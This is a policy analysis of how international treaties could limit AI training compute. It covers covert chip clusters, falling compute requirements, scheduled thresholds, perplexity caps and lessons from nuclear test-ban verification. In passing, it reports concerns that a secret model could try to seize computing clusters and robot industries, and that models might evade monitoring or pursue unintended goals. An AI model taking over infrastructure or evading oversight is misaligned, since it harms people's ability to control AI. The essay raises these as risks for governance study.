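A reader of the scenario questioned why the covert project would take more than ten years to do what otherwise takes one. In the branch where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in 2031. In the branch with a covert project, the reader calculated, that project takes until about 2044, although the pause began in 2030. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert side has very little of it. With 500,000 chips against roughly 100 million, the covert project has a two-hundredth of the compute. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, it would work at about one-fourteenth of the speed, which roughly fits the dates.

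The crossing formula gives a similar result with the right inputs. Suppose the missing year of work amounts to about 10³⁰ FLOP, which 100 million chips would perform in about ten months. The covert project can perform about 1/160 of that in a year. At 1.5× a year, it needs more than 12 years to close the gap. At 3×, it needs 4.6 years, and at 10×, 2.2 years. (Treating a research programme as one training run is crude, since much of the work consists of experiments that depend on one another.)

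"More than a decade" therefore depends on slow progress as well as a distant target. Under these assumptions, 14 years corresponds to an efficiency factor of about 1.4× a year, and 10 years to about 1.7×. The difference matters because Plan A delays superintelligence only until 2040. The published estimates of g are too uncertain to distinguish 1.4× from 1.7×, although the forecasters used their own, more detailed model.

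A developer with half a million hidden chips could still match many frozen models almost immediately. This is tolerable under Plan A because the declared models keep advancing, but it would not be under an agreement that froze them.

B's shortfall also depends on when the deal begins. In this scenario, it begins about a year before the milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the deal came later, B's hidden chips might already hold a system that could do much of the remaining research, and B's shortfall would be smaller from the first day.

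### Disputes about the covert project's rate of progress

Plan A's policies should slow algorithmic progress, but they also make all AI research public. AI Futures Project staff acknowledge that some progress would leak to a covert project, and they want declared companies to advance mostly by adding chips because hidden researchers can't copy those. They also expect companies to invest less in new methods if competitors can read about them immediately. According to a comment on the scenario, its co-author Romeo Dean has since conceded that most of the slowdown in research must come from regulation rather than transparency.

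One critic doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The critic expects that regulators would struggle to recognise which published methods were important, and that companies in other countries would copy a useful one before diplomats could agree to ban it. Halving the speed of progress halves ln(g) and so doubles the time needed to close a given shortfall. In the example with the 160-fold shortfall, this would keep the covert project from its target for ten years only if methods would otherwise have improved by less than 2.8× a year, which is slightly below the central estimate of the 2024 study and far below the higher estimates.

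The critic would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips instead. The AI Futures Project considers this plausible but worries about what a covert project could do if nobody else had large amounts of compute. In one illustration, a covert project with about 100,000 chips improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040, or 1.3× to 1.6× a year, and is then a few years from automating AI research. At such rates, the detection limit in the first worked case would last roughly 13 to 27 years. The illustration isn't a forecast, but it shows how slow the AI Futures Project thinks hidden research might be once it can no longer follow the declared companies' work.

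Another participant in the discussion favours letting algorithms improve while governments heavily restrict the supply of chips. The participant thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years, because researchers with few chips would find new methods more slowly. But a different critic thinks researchers will probably publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. A reader replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a similar combined share for the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, but their experiments measured past improvements and can't rule out a new kind of algorithm.

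### When small machines are enough

Even if the covert project stays slow, the compute needed for a dangerous model may eventually fall so far that finding large clusters no longer helps. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other will become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough for such a model, since anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. According to the post, Plan A should achieve its aims before this happens, within a few decades at most.

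The formula can be used to estimate how slowly methods must improve for the limit to last "a few decades". If a dangerous model needs 10³⁰ FLOP at first and methods improve by 3× a year, it takes 15 years for the requirement to fall to what one server with eight H100s could provide in a year. At 10× a year, it takes 7 years. It takes 30 years only if methods improve by no more than about 1.7× a year.

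Barnett gives no date for the more extreme endpoint, at which a single consumer graphics card is enough. For a model that first took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a card a fifth as fast as an H100, running for a year, would be enough after about eleven years of 3× annual efficiency gains, or three years of 60× gains. That point may never arrive if training such a model always takes more compute than one card can supply.

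Calculating these dates requires the starting value of C, which nobody knows for a dangerous capability that no model has reached. Barnett points out that nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Governments may learn that a limit was too high only after someone has trained the model it was supposed to prevent, so he recommends acting before there is a clear warning.

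## Keeping a compute limit useful as training gets cheaper

A fixed legal limit on training compute permits more capable models every year as algorithms become more efficient. Governments can lower the limit, change the measure it uses, slow research into more efficient algorithms, or reduce what a rival gains by cheating.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep prohibiting that capability. This means cutting it tenfold every 1 / log₁₀(g) years, which is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. The table applies both rates to the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The last column gives the cost of renting H100s for a run at the limit, at $3 per chip-hour.

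| Prohibited above | Date at 3× a year | Date at 10× a year | Hardware that reaches the limit | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | start | start | 80 H100s for a year | $2.1 million |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 8 H100s for a year | $210,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | one H100 for nine months | $21,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | one H100 for a month | $2,100 |
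| 10²⁰ FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years | one H100 for three days | $210 |

At first, the ban affects organisations that can spend two million dollars on a training run. After two cuts to the limit, it affects anyone with a modest research grant. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, so a university could barely repeat that project under the limit in the bottom row. The treaty could exempt narrow scientific models, but inspectors would then have to confirm that each exempted model was as narrow as its owner said.

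Governments would have to tighten the hardware rules too. A cluster at the draft's registration level of 16 H100s needs five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only six months to reach 10²³. To keep the five-year margin after the first cut, governments would have to register anything faster than 1.6 H100s, including a laboratory's only AI server. After the second cut, the rule would cover a good gaming card.

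Registration also brings inspectors closer to private data. Under the draft, treaty staff may examine the training data of monitored runs, with restrictions to protect medical records, trade secrets, banking data and classified material. A hospital or bank that trains a small model might reasonably worry about this even if the restrictions work.

Barnett suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and giving them remote access to large data centres instead. Universities and small firms could keep training models, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. However, researchers would depend on a few cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that a customer can divide a job among several providers, so the providers would have to share records.

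Chips that count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Over those five and a half to eight years, a threshold that falls 3× a year would drop by a factor of 420 to 6,600. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the start.

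Someone also has to decide when to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly, and suggest a revision when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a similar task to its technical staff. The draft treats models trained with 10²² FLOP as harmless so far, but warns that further research could change this.

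Threshold revisions based on measured models don't require anyone to predict g, but they reflect only the progress that developers disclose, and an agreement that stops large training runs leaves fewer new models to measure. A fixed timetable avoids the wait for new measurements but can be badly wrong. If negotiators assume 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the threshold is about 120 times too high after four years. If they assume 10× and the true rate is 3×, it is too low by the same factor and bans a lot of harmless work.

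The agreement may itself slow algorithmic progress. In the theoretical model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers need compute for experiments, so when compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI agents can complete also grows half as fast. A timetable for lowering the compute limit could therefore become too strict if it is based on progress before the agreement.

However low the threshold, B's hidden cluster is no easier to find than before.

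### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Domestic regulators have often had the opposite worry, that a fixed threshold will catch too many models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

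The forecast starts from a projection of the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1× a year in the median case. It assumes that 30 to 40 percent of this compute will go to training released models, and divides that share among large and small runs in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The data cover only notable models, so the median forecast is more likely to be too low than too high.

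A threshold defined relative to the largest training run gives regulators a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. The AI Act lets officials change its compute threshold but contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend raising that threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

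A relative threshold makes sense for examining the newest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, but it is a poor way to contain a known danger because it rises while the compute needed to create that danger falls. Kumar and Manning put the growth in training compute for frontier models at 4× to 5× a year. At 4.5×, a relative threshold rises about twentyfold in two years. If efficiency also improves 3× a year, a capability that initially needed a run at the threshold will need less than 1/180 of the new threshold after those two years.

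B could also raise the relative threshold by declaring one enormous run, which would legalise larger runs for everybody. If the agreement instead freezes the size of the largest run, the relative threshold becomes fixed and loses its value at the same rate as any other fixed threshold.

### Restricting research that makes training cheaper

Scher and colleagues' draft combines compute limits with restrictions on algorithmic research, to slow the decline in compute requirements. In the version Barnett describes, states would restrict research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across scattered clusters. People could still use existing models and, ideally, do most other research.

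If such rules cut the yearly efficiency factor from 10× to 3×, governments would need to lower the threshold tenfold every 2.1 years instead of every year. A hidden project would also have fewer published methods to copy.

It's much harder to verify what people are thinking about than where their chips are. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. So far, fairly few people can advance the leading models, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But some could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research, and its rivals then couldn't confirm that it has no secret programme.

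The burden on science would depend on which research officials restricted. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed at most eight H100s, so a limit on chips would leave much of this research possible, and governments would have to regulate the research itself. Some of it looks like ordinary computer science. A faster routine for moving numbers around a chip, or a better way to remove duplicate web pages, may help weather forecasting or search engines as well as language models. Officials would have to judge each method's likely effect on AI before anyone had tested it at scale.

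Some critics of Plan A would go further and restrict the spread of AI knowledge itself. One proposes security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure, citing American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such controls can last. AI Futures Project staff reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. The governments would also have to trust each other, because if Chinese and American officials work in each other's laboratories, both governments will learn of any very efficient method and could run it secretly. The critic accepts this and expects the controls only to cause delay, which he values because it gives people more time to find a solution.

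Automated AI researchers would defeat most of these measures. By the earlier estimate, one H100-equivalent can run about ten copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, so a hundred hidden chips could run about a thousand. Inspectors would have no publications, resignations or interviews to check for these copies. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate the work. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people use trained models, even on small clusters, either by recognising forbidden research as it happens or by checking that chips run only approved models.

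Research restrictions therefore work best if governments adopt them early. METR estimated that AI had already caused most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that some of the advantage of acting early is gone. However, outsiders don't know how much of the work there could continue with only a hundred chips.

### Letting declared models advance together

Under Plan A, B may still match an old model, but the plan is designed to make that match less valuable. In Astral Codex Ten's description, the United States and China would keep training better models under a capability ceiling that they raise together, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. By the time a hidden project matched the models of 2030, both governments would openly have something better.

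Most of the growth would come from more chips. The two countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, with AIs at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that more chips secure a lasting lead. It compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one that always spends $1,000. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware help both, but each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less, so the bigger spender's advantage eventually becomes small. On the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a loss about 0.18 lower than one trained with a hundredth as much compute. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the same hundredfold advantage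 lowers the loss by only 0.07.

This argument is weaker against Plan A than it appears. Half of the small developer's progress in such a model can come from cheaper hardware, which B couldn't buy under an agreement that tracks new chips. Models with a small difference in loss can also differ greatly in ability. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a hundredfold compute advantage has the same value at every scale.

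The planned pause is a more serious weakness because it gives the hidden project a fixed target. Suppose the last model before the pause took 200 times as much compute as the hidden cluster can supply in a year. To be able to match that model in a one-year run by the end of a five-year pause, the hidden project would have to make its methods 2.9× more efficient each year. For a ten-year pause, it would need only 1.7× a year. Distillation would lower both rates.

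Plan A treats the agreement as temporary partly for this reason. Astral Codex Ten also expects political support for the agreement to fail eventually. The START and New START treaties limited Russian and American nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by the post's count. Staff of the AI Futures Project think diplomatic failure is much more likely than a successful covert project. They put the chance that the AI deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts, undetected, by the same date at about 10 percent.

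Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the aim was to slow the arrival of superintelligence to "maybe a decade or so". Several critics think this is far too short. One doubts that people could keep control of millions of expert-level AIs, however closely both governments watched them. Barnett's position leads to a similar objection, because Plan A deliberately creates models that can automate AI research. He considers such models catastrophically dangerous because they may develop more dangerous successors, and he would prevent anyone from training them.

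The critic who would dismantle the chip factories argues that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to negotiate again. He also hopes that relations between the great powers will improve over a century, as they did between France and Germany. He thinks joint scaling makes cheating more rewarding, because a secret model smarter than the declared ones could try to take over the vast computing clusters and robot industries that the agreement had allowed.

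The AI Futures Project worries about covert projects, and it also objects that a long halt would leave the world with less help from capable AI if the agreement failed. The dispute depends mostly on how long two rivals would keep such an agreement and how much expert-level AI would contribute to alignment. Neither side has much evidence.

### Defining the limit by capability

Plan A's ceiling applies to what models can do, so officials need a way to measure that. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggests perplexity as a shared yardstick. It describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and it publishes OpenAI's own results. Eight days later, in November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for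 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Developers would agree on a series of perplexity levels, and no developer would go below the next level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

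A limit on perplexity doesn't need scheduled updates to keep up with more efficient pre-training. If a new method reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies at that perplexity. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a better basis than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

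Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and sets out three drawbacks.

Perplexity measures only pre-training, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Perplexity can even rank models in the wrong order. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3.

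Developers could also easily worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

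Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from base-model perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. On these figures, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The true slowdown might be smaller, because developers in this period were also free to improve pre-training, and under a limit they would put more effort into everything else.

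A and B would at least need a text that neither had used for training. Ivanov used text written after every model's training data ended and got similar results with web pages, code and a mixture of other material. A broad set of tests after training would answer Kaplan's first objection, but Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can yet reliably translate a score into a level of risk.

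Inspectors can't test the capabilities of a model they don't have, so B can submit its declared model for every test while improving a hidden one. Tests of declared models can still help officials set a compute threshold, because they show the least compute anyone has openly used to reach a given capability. A must then estimate how much less B might need for a secret run.

### Compute as a first filter

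Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Small models often outperform much larger ones, better data and later training add abilities that the compute total doesn't reflect, and the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. She concluded that thresholds like those governments had adopted were likely to fail, and preferred thresholds that adjust as the field changes and account for other measures.

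Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler acknowledge in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defend it as an "initial filter", a phrase *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also uses. A regulator can learn how much compute a model uses cheaply and before training has finished, and an outsider can check the figure. The threshold determines which models to test, and the test results determine what their developers must do. Heim and Koessler prefer compute to the number of parameters because it is easier to monitor.

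The evidence on efficiency, including the small models distilled from R1, supports much of Hooker's description. But that description is a weaker objection to a filter than to a ban. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing. The serious error is to miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This happens more often as training needs less compute, so even a filter needs regular revision.

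An undeclared training run skips the testing step, so Hooker's objection is more damaging under a treaty than under domestic law. But a treaty also has fewer alternatives to a compute limit.

### How much undetected cheating to accept

Negotiators who rely on a compute limit must decide how many hidden chips they can tolerate. Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear tests. In 1958, experts from eight countries meeting in Geneva designed a network of about 180 monitoring stations, which they expected to identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. New American data soon suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Theorists also calculated that a state could muffle a test by conducting it in a large cavern.

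President Eisenhower responded in 1960 by proposing to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union wanted a moratorium on smaller tests as well. By 1963, the two sides were also arguing over inspections of suspicious tremors. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments.

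In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country could control or measure an explosion's power exactly, so they agreed not to treat one or two slight accidental breaches a year as violations. American officials still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the estimates of Soviet tests were too high because the rock at the two countries' test sites differed. A limit in FLOP would need a similar allowance, since estimates of training compute based on chips are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

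The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, although its designers planned the monitoring system to detect explosions of about one kiloton or larger. Supporters argued that a state could learn little of military value from the smaller tests it might hide. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that argument.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave senators a useful standard in 1988, when they were considering a missile treaty. The United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit, but it didn't have to be certain of catching every violation.

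For A and B, this standard gives a number of chips. The verified model from the earlier worked case took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and we assume distillation cuts the compute B needs to match it by a factor of five. The table shows the largest hidden cluster A could tolerate, depending on how long A wants to have before B can start a one-year training run that matches the model.

| Period of protection | 3× a year | 10× a year |
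|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,600 H100-equivalents | 790 |
| 2 years | 880 | 79 |
| 5 years | 33 | less than one |

Better instruments gradually made a nuclear explosion of a given size easier to detect. Under a compute limit, however, the same hidden chips become more useful as algorithms improve. Negotiators could therefore accept a few hundred hidden chips in a two-year agreement, but the same number would be far too many in a five-year one.

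Nitze's standard also depends on when A finds out. Suppose B hides 80 chips and faces a 20 percent chance of exposure each year. In the worked case without distillation, if methods improve 3× a year, B finishes after about 6.7 years, and A has a 78 percent chance of discovering the project before then. At 10× a year, B finishes after 3.5 years and A's chance falls to 54 percent. Some discoveries would come only weeks before training ends, too late for A to do much unless it had already planned its response.
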